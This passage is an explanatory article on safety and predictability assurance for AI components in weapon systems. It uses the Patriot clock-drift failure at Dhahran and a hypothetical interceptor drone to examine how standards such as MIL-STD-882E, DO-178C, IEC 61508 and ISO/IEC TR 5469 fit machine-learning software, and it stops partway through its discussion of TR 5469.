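# Predictability and functional-safety assurance for AI components in weapon systems

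## What do safety and predictability mean for a weapon?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system's control functions working correctly or failing safely. Engineers apply it to railway signals, chemical plants and aircraft. Armed forces apply it to weapons, for example to the circuit that arms a warhead or the software that stops a ship's gun from firing into the ship's own superstructure. For decades the discipline dealt with hardware and with programs that people had written line by line. Weapons and military planning tools now also contain AI components, such as image classifiers and language models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. No programmer wrote the rules that produce such a component's output, so the people who approve, command and operate the system need other grounds for expecting it to work as intended. The strength of those grounds depends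 on the system's predictability, which is how well people can say beforehand what it will do in given conditions and how sure they can be.

### Harm that nobody intended

Weapons are built to cause harm, and one that hurts no one may have failed, so a definition of weapon safety has to start from what the users intended. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines an accident as harm that an autonomous weapon does to people nobody intended to harm, or at a time or place nobody intended.

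American policy rests on the same idea. In the foreword to the US Department of Defense's *System Safety*, the standard that weapon programmes know as MIL-STD-882E, the department commits itself to protecting personnel from "accidental" death and injury while it carries out its mission. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on autonomous weapons, has among its stated purposes to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", an engagement being one use of force by a weapon against one target or group of targets. The hazard is therefore the unintended, mistimed or misdirected effect, and the explosion as such is not a hazard at all. (Strictly, a hazard is a condition that could lead to unintended harm, and the harmful event itself is a mishap. An interceptor locked on to an air ambulance is a hazard; the crash is a mishap.)

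Somebody has to state the intention precisely before the mission, because after a vague order such as "protect the base" nobody can say whether a given strike was an accident. Safety is also a matter of degree. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025), a paper on automated driving, uses the car industry's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It argues that some risk always remains, because developers cannot foresee every situation a system will meet in the open world.

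### An interceptor over an airfield

A hypothetical interceptor drone system defends an airfield against attack drones using two AI components. The drone carries a neural network (a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training) that classifies aircraft from camera images. A language-model assistant on the ground drafts engagement plans, which set out where the interceptor may fly, until when, and against what. An officer reads each draft and approves or rejects it. The assistant is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a military decision that a person then makes. It doesn't control the warhead, but if a tired officer misses a wrong time in a plan and approves it, the error can do as much damage as a wrong label from the classifier.

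Three hazards matter most:

- The interceptor engages a crewed aircraft.
- The interceptor leaves its area.
- The interceptor fires after the order has lapsed.

They correspond to the wrong target, the wrong place and the wrong time. All three are plausible. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) gives examples similar to the first two: a weapon that mistakes a civilian bus for a military vehicle, and weapons that enter enemy territory against their commander's intent because a language model misinterpreted an instruction. The third becomes pressing when a drone flies without a radio link, because nobody can then cancel its order. Ayeza Areej's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security News Wire) relays two reports of such flights from the war in Ukraine in 2026. A Ukrainian developer said that ten drones had attacked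 Russian soldiers after losing their link. In July, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was found to carry an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna. Both accounts come from parties to the war, and the second is inferred from wreckage.

### What safety is not

Reliability is the likelihood that a system performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions. An interceptor with a flat battery is unreliable, but it is safe with respect to the three hazards above. If the classifier in a working interceptor labels an airliner as a drone, higher reliability makes the interceptor more likely to hit the airliner.

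Security concerns deliberate interference. Boulanin separates accidental risks from misuse and adversarial risks, such as an enemy poisoning a model's training data. The distinction helps decide who should work on what, but it holds less well for weapons than for cars because weapons normally operate against opponents who try to deceive them. Fog and enemy deception can both cause the wrong label that leads an interceptor to hit an aircraft, and the harm to the crew is the same. UNIDIR's definition of failure, taken from the 2012 version of the American directive, includes jamming, decoys and enemy cyber attacks as well as coding errors and human mistakes.

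Lawfulness is a separate test. If a commander orders an unlawful strike and the weapon carries it out exactly as intended, there is a crime but no accident. Conversely, the law of armed conflict does not apply when a drone crashes into a hangar during peacetime training, but the crash is still a safety matter. UNIDIR accordingly treats accidents as the broader set of cases. When the Department of Defense announced the 2023 directive, it named the law of war and weapon-safety rules as distinct things to comply with, and listed demonstrated reliability under realistic conditions as a separate item. The legal test may also raise problems that safety engineering does not settle. For example, the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process counts as discriminating, in the legal sense of telling lawful targets from protected ones, if nobody can explain its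 outcome.

### Four properties that people confuse

People discussing AI in weapons often conflate four separate properties, using "deterministic" to mean "safe" and "non-deterministic" to mean "unpredictable".

A system is *deterministic* if the same input, from the same internal state, always produces the same output. It is *repeatable* if repeating a trial gives the same result, within some tolerance. It is *predictable* to the extent that people can say beforehand what it will do. It is *correct* if it does what it should.

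A trained classifier whose settings no longer change is a fixed calculation, so on suitably controlled hardware it gives an identical picture the same label every time. In *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, Camacho (2026), who works for a vendor of software-testing tools, makes the usual claim that classical software gives the same outputs for the same inputs and deep-learning models do not. Camacho's evidence is that small changes in lighting or sensor noise alter a model's output, but these are changes in the input. The classifier's results are not repeatable in the field because no camera delivers the identical picture twice. This matters because, as Nolte and colleagues explain, the strong nonlinearity that lets these models fit almost any pattern also lets a slight variation in the input produce a large change in the output. A language-model assistant, however,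 can produce two different plans from the same request, because such models normally choose each next word by a weighted random draw.

Unlike the rest, predictability depends on people as well as on the machine. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. A classifier that labels every glider as an attack drone is wrong but predictable. The airfield commander can work around this error by grounding the interceptor whenever the local gliding club flies. An error that occurs once in ten thousand pictures, for no known reason, is rarer but much harder to plan around.

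Predictability also depends on what people want to predict. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the object of prediction is an indicator such as performance or safety, at any scale from a single query to a whole field of technology. A test team may be able to forecast the classifier's error rate over a season quite well without being able to forecast a single error. The season's error rate helps a procurement official, but the officer who approves tonight's plan wants to know whether the classifier will make an error tonight.

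### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

The standard example of a deterministic system that failed its users is a Patriot missile battery, which contained no AI. During the Gulf War, the US Army was using the battery to defend the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, against air attack. When an Iraqi Scud missile came in, the battery did not fire, and the Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO), which audits for Congress, traced the cause.

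After the radar first detected a missile, the Patriot's computer calculated a "range gate", the patch of sky where the missile should appear next, and processed only the radar returns from inside it. If the missile appeared there, the system tracked it. The calculation needed the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted that count into seconds using 24-bit registers.

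One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the computer cut it off. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out the remainder in 1992. With 23 binary digits after the point, the stored value is 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 comes to about 0.34 seconds. GAO gives these values:

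| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the last figure would be about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large, because the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half, after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

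Skeel noticed that the clock drift alone does not explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times carry the same error, subtraction removes nearly all of it. But to cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, and they inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated drift in the result.

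The Army had warning of the problem. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli use of the system was unusual, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't specify how long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

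The Patriot was deterministic, and its error was repeatable because any battery running the same software for the same number of hours would have drifted by the same amount. The error was also predictable, since extending the Israeli figure from eight hours to twenty takes one line of arithmetic. GAO found that Army officials had not used the data to work out how long the system could run. Engineers had designed the Patriot to operate for a few hours at one site in Europe, and officials still assumed that nobody would run it for days.

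The Scud, not the Patriot, harmed people, so under UNIDIR's definition the episode is a failure and hardly an accident. Functional safety still covers it, because people had relied on a protective function that did not work, as when an airbag fails to inflate. Similarly, keeping the interceptor on the ground removes all three hazards but leaves the airfield open to attack. Even with a correct clock, the Patriot might not have saved the barracks. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), testimony given two months later, found that the project manager's main documents did not support his claim of success against 70 per cent of the Scuds.

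### Technical and operational predictability

At Dhahran, there was a gap between what the machine would do and what people expected of it in use. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for UNIDIR, addresses this kind of gap by distinguishing technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether a system performs as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability concerns how far people can anticipate its individual actions once it is deployed in a real place against a real opponent.

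A system can be technically predictable without being operationally predictable. Even if the interceptor's classifier scores in the field exactly as it did on the test range, the officer cannot say which way the drone will turn at 02:40, because that depends on where the attackers come from. Some of this unpredictability is intended, since people would hardly need to let the drone steer itself if they could foresee every manoeuvre. The officer only needs to foresee whether any of the three hazards can occur, which is why commanders fix limits on place, time and target type before a mission.

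Operational predictability also varies with the operator. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude from the institute's research that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and that it depends on the operators' understanding of the system and on its surroundings, among other things. A manufacturer therefore cannot give the interceptor a predictability rating that would hold for every crew and every airfield. A tester can honestly describe its predictability only within an operating domain, which is the stated conditions of place, weather, targets and interference in which the system is intended to work and has been shown to work.

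### Harm with no part broken

Traditional safety analysis begins with faults, such as a stuck valve, a corroded wire or a programming error. AI components can also be unsafe in many cases where nothing has broken. Safety engineers call this functional insufficiency. Camacho describes it in defence terms as a case where the sensors work as designed, the software executes correctly and the model behaves as trained, but the outcome is still unacceptable. It happens most often when conditions in the field differ from those in the development data.

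The interceptor's first hazard can arise in this way. Suppose the developers trained the classifier on thousands of pictures of attack drones and airliners, nearly all in daylight. One evening a piloted light aircraft approaches head-on against a low sun. It has a propeller, straight wings and a small outline, and most training pictures with those features showed drones. The network labels it a drone with high confidence. A technician who took the interceptor apart afterwards would find no fault, because the network computed the function it had learned in training. Replacing parts would not help, nor would adding a second copy of the network, which would make the same mistake.

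An engineer also cannot find the problem by reading the program. According to Nolte and colleagues, the largest models have trillions of interacting parameters, more than a person can follow. Spazian and colleagues list the usual problems with data as gaps, poor quality, errors, and differences between development and deployment data. The last is a particular worry for armed forces that adopt civilian models, a practice that *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) draws attention to.

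Researchers disagree about how much of this is peculiar to AI. In a UNIDIR announcement of a later study, Holland Michel called autonomous systems unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Nolte and colleagues are more sceptical of such contrasts. They argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world and would affect any system that had to act in it, however it was built. The Dhahran failure partly supports this, since hand-written software also failed when it met conditions outside its design. The difference is that, once the Israeli data had arrived, the Army could find the faulty conversion, calculate its effect after any number of hours of operation and correct it. In the case of the light aircraft against the sun, the developers can add pictures and retrain the network, but they have no formula for working out which other aircraft it would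 get wrong.

### Frozen models and models that go on learning

Everything so far assumes a frozen model, one whose settings stay fixed after training. Areej notes that most AI systems are frozen. This has a great practical advantage, because the model in the fielded weapon is the same one the testers tested. A frozen model can still get worse at its job when the enemy brings a new type of drone or winter changes the background. But because the model itself hasn't changed, old test results remain true of the old conditions.

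A model that keeps learning after deployment takes that away. Each update changes the function that the network computes, including for cases other than those that prompted it. Suppose the interceptor adjusts its classifier after every flight. A week of attacks by small propeller-driven drones may make it better at spotting them but also, because the classifier uses the same settings for all aircraft, quicker to label a light aircraft as a drone. Wendell Wallach argued in IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016) that every fix or new feature can alter a complex system in ways that only further extensive testing reveals, that learning makes this worse, and that no military can afford to keep testing a system that never stops changing. Human programmers caused a small instance of this problem in the Patriot when they only partly inserted the time routine.

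An opponent can also influence what a model learns. Camouflage, decoys and electronic deception distort a frozen model's input only while they are in use. Areej points out that if the model learns from its input, the same techniques can create weaknesses in how it adapts. For example, an enemy could fly harmless decoys of a chosen shape over the airfield for a month until the interceptor had learned to ignore that shape.

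Nolte and colleagues say that systems that learn unsupervised while running pose an additional category of challenges for safety engineers, and they exclude these systems from their analysis. Camacho describes two arrangements that would make the problem more manageable. In the first, learning takes place away from the weapon, and the developers validate the retrained model before uploading it. In the second, two copies run on the platform. One acts while the other learns, and the learning copy takes over only after it has met defined criteria. Both arrangements turn continual learning into a series of frozen models with a check between them. The second relies heavily on that check, which has to run on board without the test range, staff or weeks that were available for testing the original model.

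## What do weapon-safety standards require of software, and where does machine learning not fit?

The interceptor's developers would have to take the whole system through MIL-STD-882E before an American unit could fly it. The Department of Defense issued this edition of the standard in May 2012, a few months before neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition, and it has no separate rules for software that learns. It still covers such software, because it defines software as computer instructions together with the data that enable a computer to perform its functions, and a trained network's numerical settings are data of that kind. The classifier and the language-model assistant therefore fall under the same requirements as a hand-written program.

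### Severity and probability

Engineers first list the hazards and place each one in a severity category according to the harm it could cause. Catastrophic means a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, and losses of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. An injury that makes someone miss a day of work is Marginal, and anything milder is Negligible. Because one death is enough for the highest category, an interceptor that hits a two-seat trainer and one that hits a full airliner both rate as Catastrophic.

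Engineers then estimate the mishap's probability, preferably from measured rates. The two ratings together give a risk level. The example values in brackets come from an appendix to the standard that is only guidance.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
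| Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.000001 to 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 0.000001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists, and training and warnings cannot achieve it. A hazard that could kill someone is therefore rated at least Medium as long as it exists.

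The assessed risk depends heavily on the unit of exposure. Suppose a relay in the interceptor's arming circuit sticks and sets off the warhead in one flight out of 20,000. The probability per flight is 0.00005, which is Remote, so the risk is Serious. If each interceptor makes 400 flights in its life, the probability over that life is about 0.02, which is Probable, so the risk is High. MIL-STD-882E allows either unit if the programme documents its numerical definitions. The Department of the Air Force (2026), in its safety rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre in Tennessee, calls a hazard probability meaningless without a stated period of exposure.

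Once they have a risk level, engineers must eliminate the hazard if they can. Otherwise they work through these measures, from most to least effective: change the design, add a protective device (such as an interlock that blocks the warhead), add a warning, and only then rely on signs, training and procedures (such as ordering an officer to check each draft plan). For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on that last group alone.

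### Control instead of probability

For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces failure probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware, which it divides into five software control categories. Engineers can count how often relays stick, but they have no such record for a new program. The Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data because most software serves only one application.

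Control category and severity together determine a software criticality index from 1 to 5. The index sets the level of rigour, which is how much analysis and testing the program must do. The table shows the Catastrophic column, where a death is possible.

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum work | Risk recorded if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
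| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | As above | High |
| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another device must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent protection against each hazard | 2 | As above, without code | Serious |
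| 4, Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | As above, without design or code | Medium |
| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety | 5 | None | None |

At index 4, which occurs only at lower severities, software needs safety-specific testing but no analysis. The index sets the amount of analysis and testing required and does not measure risk. A low number means that more of this work is needed, not that the design is unacceptable. Engineers assess the risk afterwards, when they judge how much confidence the completed work justifies.

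MIL-STD-882E describes the work for each index in a single line. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes borrowing methods from the car industry's functional-safety standard, notes that the military standard does little to define measures matched to each level of risk. Programmes fill in the detail from handbooks such as the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

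### The interceptor in the matrix

In the first case, the classifier acts alone. The drone has lost its radio link, its camera picks up an aircraft, and the warhead fires if the network labels the aircraft an attack drone. The classifier is in category 1 because no person or device can intervene between the label and the explosion. Since the target could be a crewed aircraft, the index is 1.

The developers now add an interlock. A receiver on the drone picks up the transponder signals that most crewed aircraft broadcast, and a short hand-written program blocks the warhead when such a signal comes from nearby. If the interlock has time to act, the classifier moves to category 2. Its index is still 1, because under the standard a single layer of protection does not change the index for Catastrophic hazards. To reach category 3, the developers would need redundant and independent protection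 against each hazard. The receiver would miss a glider without a transponder, so they might add a check against the airfield's radar. They might also require a separate device to complete the firing command. The index then becomes 2, and the programme no longer has to analyse the classifier's code.

The greater benefit is that much of the safety argument now depends on the interlocks. These are themselves safety-critical, so engineers must analyse them closely, but engineers know how to analyse a few hundred lines of ordinary code.

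The language-model assistant only informs the officer, so most engineers would place it in category 4, Influential. Its index is 3, so nobody has to analyse its design or code. Suppose it writes 05:00 instead of 03:00 as the time when the order lapses, the officer misses the error, and at 04:10 the interceptor destroys an arriving air ambulance. An error by the lone classifier could cause the same deaths, but the standard requires much less work on the assistant. If the programme skipped the required work, it would record a Medium risk for the assistant and a High risk for the lone classifier.

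The wording of the standard gives some grounds to resist this placement. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard defines as applying only to mishaps of Marginal or Negligible severity. Information that could lead to a death is "safety-critical", and software that supplies it for critical decisions belongs in category 3 if the system has several redundant, independent protections. An assistant with only one tired officer checking its output fits neither category. But the matrix includes a cell for category 4 with Catastrophic severity, which would be pointless if the definition applied strictly. Given this ambiguity, a cautious safety engineer could insist on index 2 or 1, and a programme manager short of money could settle for 3.

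The lighter treatment makes sense only if the operator catches errors in the information. Department of the Air Force rules for the Arnold complex assume limited human reliability, putting the probability of error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1. Where human action is a principal safeguard, analysts may not rate a mishap as less likely than level C, which is "Occasional" in MIL-STD-882E. In that standard's risk matrix, a mishap that could kill someone is a High risk at that level.

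### What index 1 demands of a neural network

A team that applies index 1 to a classifier has to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. In *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, three engineers from the US Navy's air and sea systems commands (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) listed among the Navy's open questions what it means to analyse architecture, design or code when even the developer has only a limited understanding of how the network works. The answer is different for each item.

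**Requirements.** "The classifier shall not label a crewed aircraft as an attack drone" is a good requirement for the system, but it gives an engineer nothing to check the network against, because nobody can define a crewed aircraft in terms of pixel values. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), Kroll and Berzins, two computer scientists at the Naval Postgraduate School, trace the problem to how developers specify such software. A conventional specification either lists the correct output for every input or states the rules for computing it. A list is impossible for the classifier, because even a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The developers trained a network because they had no rules to state either. The specification exists only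 implicitly, in the choice of training pictures and of the score that the training process tried to improve. Kroll and Berzins ask what engineers are supposed to verify the software against without an explicit specification.

The difficulty lies mainly with the wrong-target hazard, the only one of the interceptor's three hazards that depends on a concept the network had to learn from examples. An engineer can specify the other two, leaving the area and firing after the order has lapsed, exactly, using coordinates and clock time.

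Architecture analysis still works as well as ever at the level of the whole drone. Engineers can trace which signals reach the warhead and confirm that the classifier has no path around the interlock. Inside the network, "architecture" means the number and arrangement of layers. Engineers can read these off a diagram, but they cannot tell from it what the network does. Two networks with identical layers compute different functions if one is trained on aircraft and the other on skin diseases.

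**Design.** In a hand-written program, design is the stage between setting the general structure and writing the code, when someone decides, for example, that one routine will estimate speed and another will compare it with a limit. A trained network has no such stage. The nearest equivalent is the design of the training, where developers decide which pictures to collect, who labels them, and which mistakes to penalize most. Engineers can review these decisions, and a good review might well notice that the training set has few pictures of light aircraft against a low sun. But they would be reviewing how the network was produced, without directly examining the network itself.

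**Code.** The program that runs a network is short and repetitive. Each unit in a typical network multiplies its inputs *x* by stored weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and passes on the result if it is positive:

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A reviewer can and should confirm that the program multiplies and adds correctly, because a memory error could make even a well-trained network fail. But the weights are in a separate file, and every finding of the code review would still be true if somebody replaced them with weights trained for an unrelated task.

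**Testing.** In-depth safety testing is the only requirement that carries over directly, because a tester can show the classifier pictures without knowing how it works. Testing therefore has to provide assurance that the standard divides among five activities. Regression testing, one of the suggested test tasks, also takes more work. After a change to ordinary software, engineers can often justify repeating only the tests that the change could have affected. Retraining can alter the network's output for any picture, so they have no safe way to choose which tests to leave out.

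A programme can still field the classifier. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the programme records the software's contribution as a High risk, and the programme manager decides either to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal request to someone with the authority to accept the risk. The procedure assumes that more money could complete the work, but no amount of money would make code analysis of a neural network serve the purpose intended in the standard.

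### Loss of traceability

In all these analyses, the network lacks a chain from hazards to code that engineers can follow in both directions. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers link each safety-significant function to the software module that carries it out. A hazard leads to a high-level requirement, which leads to several low-level requirements, and each of those leads to particular lines of code and tests. Skeel could trace the Patriot's failure at Dhahran back through such a chain to the faulty time conversion.

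DO-178C, the civil aviation standard for airborne software that the American body RTCA published in 2011, makes the chain most explicit. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The level depends mainly on the severity of the failure, and there is no separate scale for control. Low-level requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Developers must show that every high-level requirement traces down to low-level requirements and code, and that all code traces back up to a requirement, which catches functions that nobody asked for.

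For the classifier, the requirement "Do not label a crewed aircraft as an attack drone" cannot be broken down into smaller requirements that trace to individual weights, because the whole network carries it out. Tracing backward from code to requirements fails too. If the network has learned to label anything dark against a low sun as a drone, no separate piece of code without a parent requirement will reveal the error. Another DO-178C safeguard becomes too easy to satisfy. At level A, tests must exercise each condition in the program and show that it can change the outcome. The program that runs a network has so few conditions that a handful of images may meet this requirement, and a tester would learn almost nothing from them about how the network classifies aircraft.

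British practice leaves more room for other kinds of evidence. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for military systems, and Defence Standard 00-055 covers their programmable elements. In the 1990s, 00-055 required formal mathematical methods for the most critical software. The standards now set goals and require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The supplier chooses the evidence and must argue that it is sufficient, whereas MIL-STD-882E specifies which analyses a programme should perform.

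This matters for machine learning because a supplier who cannot show traceability may offer other evidence. JSP 936 (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, recognises that traceability between high-level and low-level requirements is lost and calls for substitute evidence. A supplier of the interceptor might argue from the coverage of the training pictures, test results within a stated operating domain, and the interlock's ability to stop the warhead when the classifier errs. Such an argument is harder to audit than a fixed list of tasks, because its reliability depends on the people who examine it. Kroll and Berzins judged in 2022 that assurance cases for AI were still ad hoc.

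### Failure rates in IEC 61508

Chemical plants, railways and machine builders use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, or industry-specific versions of it. Unlike MIL-STD-882E, it starts by giving each safety function a numerical target, called a safety integrity level. For functions in continuous or frequent use, this is a limit on dangerous failures per hour.

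| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

A rough calculation suggests how far image classification is from this scale. A classifier that examines ten pictures a second examines 36,000 an hour. If every picture were a separate chance of a dangerous error, the classifier could make no more than one such error in 3.6 billion pictures to stay within even the upper limit for level 1. This assumption is crude, because successive pictures resemble one another and a wrong label endangers a crew only when a crewed aircraft is in view. Still, developers of image classifiers commonly report errors per hundred or per thousand pictures.

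For hardware, engineers calculate the hourly rate from data on the parts. For software, IEC 61508 drops the calculation, much as the American standard does, and lists techniques that it recommends or advises against at each level. One entry covers the use of AI to correct faults in a running system, which the standard does not recommend at levels 2, 3 and 4. The entry does not apply to a classifier that identifies aircraft, although people sometimes cite it as a ban on AI in safety functions. Developers may also use a technique that the standard does not recommend if they justify the choice. The classifier would have more difficulty meeting the ordinary entries, such as traceability from safety requirements to software design, which the standard highly recommends at levels 3 and 4.

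Industry usually gives the safety function to a simple device and keeps the complicated controller out of it. A plant can run opaque optimising software, for example, as long as a separate pressure switch shuts the valve. The interceptor's interlock follows the same pattern, but it can't measure the dangerous condition directly as a pressure switch can, because no simple instrument detects whether a person is on board an aircraft.

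### What Navy and Army engineers proposed

American safety engineers have mostly tried to extend MIL-STD-882E's procedure to learned software rather than replace it. Nagy and colleagues presented their scheme while the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which oversees weapon safety for the Navy, was looking into policy for AI functions. Their survey of the people involved found that safety engineers knew AI functions mattered for safety but had no set of rigour tasks to apply to them. It also found that the sailors and marines who would use the weapons assumed somebody had already made them safe.

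Nagy and colleagues first mark certain functions as "AI type" during the functional hazard analysis, when engineers assign control categories. A function qualifies if developers built its algorithm from approximate data, such as simulations, rather than an accurate physical equation, or from samples that represent only part of the population it will meet. Marked functions then go through a special subsystem analysis, which follows the flow of data through the function and attaches rigour tasks to it. They tried this on a mission planner for two package-delivery robots, a very different case from a weapon facing enemy deception.

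The definition is practical because it depends on how developers made the function, which avoids arguments about what counts as intelligence. It is also very broad, since practically all machine learning uses samples from a larger population, as does a simple curve that an engineer fits to wind-tunnel measurements. A programme that applied the definition literally would put some well-understood functions through the special analysis. A simpler option in such cases is to ask one of the Navy's own questions, which is whether a technique without AI could do the job.

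Kroll and Berzins suggest instead that when developers cannot specify a learned function's behaviour, they can sometimes specify the region within which it may choose, and then show that every choice in that region is safe. This works fairly well for the interceptor's route planner, because any route confined to the airspace over the airfield avoids the neighbouring town. It helps much less with the classifier, because nobody can specify the boundary between crewed aircraft and attack drones. Kroll and Berzins add that even such a proof may not guarantee safe operation, because its assumptions are hard to validate and may cease to hold.

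*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes initiatives by the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which faces pressure to field equipment quickly with few resources. The initiatives concern materiel release, the process through which the Army clears equipment for soldiers to use in testing, training or operations. They combine an adapted form of risk management with the capture and curation of data, including safety data. MIL-STD-882E does not rely on failure probabilities for software, partly because there was no usable history from which to estimate them. Systematic records from fielded AI components would at least begin to supply that history, although each retraining would put some of the older records in doubt.

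### The revision of MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense has changed the standard once since 2012, with Change 1 of September 2023, which dealt with civilian harm. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, list its additions as a commitment in the foreword, a definition of civilian harm, and a duty to identify requirements for reducing that harm and pass them on to suppliers. The definition includes civilian deaths from military operations in general, so it covers both accidental deaths and deaths that a commander foresaw. None of the additions they list changes the software matrix.

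A fuller revision has moved slowly. Defence standardisation officials decided in February 2021 to set up a joint-service working group and approved its charter that September. The group may recommend revising MIL-STD-882E, cancelling it in favour of a civilian standard, or combining the two. DeLuca and Vega (*MIL-STD-882E*, 2024) reported in October 2024 that a technical team had identified and prioritised 62 gaps in the standard, and that six review meetings were scheduled for August to October. If the group recommends a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approves it, the Air Force will prepare MIL-STD-882F in increments, with an 882G to follow. The Pentagon's chief AI office takes part as a specialist adviser.

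The Arnold complex's rules of 1 May 2026 still refer to MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, which suggests that no successor was in force by then. The Department of the Air Force has made its own adjustments at the complex, where a Serious risk under the standard counts as Medium on the local scale for hardware but High for software. If the interceptor arrived there for trials with redundant interlocks but no analysis of its classifier's design, the missing analysis would count as a High risk, just as it would if the classifier acted alone.

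## How do the newer AI standards try to close the gap?

Civil standards bodies have spent several years looking for a substitute for the design and code analysis that cannot be done on a trained network. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) with funding from the UK defence laboratory Dstl, concludes that AI methods differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers will need alternative safety arguments. It adds that there are not yet any generally agreed norms for good practice. Most of the new documents come from industrial automation, civil aviation and the car industry, so weapon programmes have to borrow from them.

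### Classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), is the broadest of these documents and a companion to IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 rates each use of AI on two scales.

The first scale is the technology class, which depends on how far known safety methods apply to the component. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the component using existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, no such methods are known. One component can contain parts from several classes. The software library that multiplies a network's weights may be Class I, while the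 trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

The second scale is the usage level, which depends on the component's role in the safety function. The interceptor examples are illustrative.

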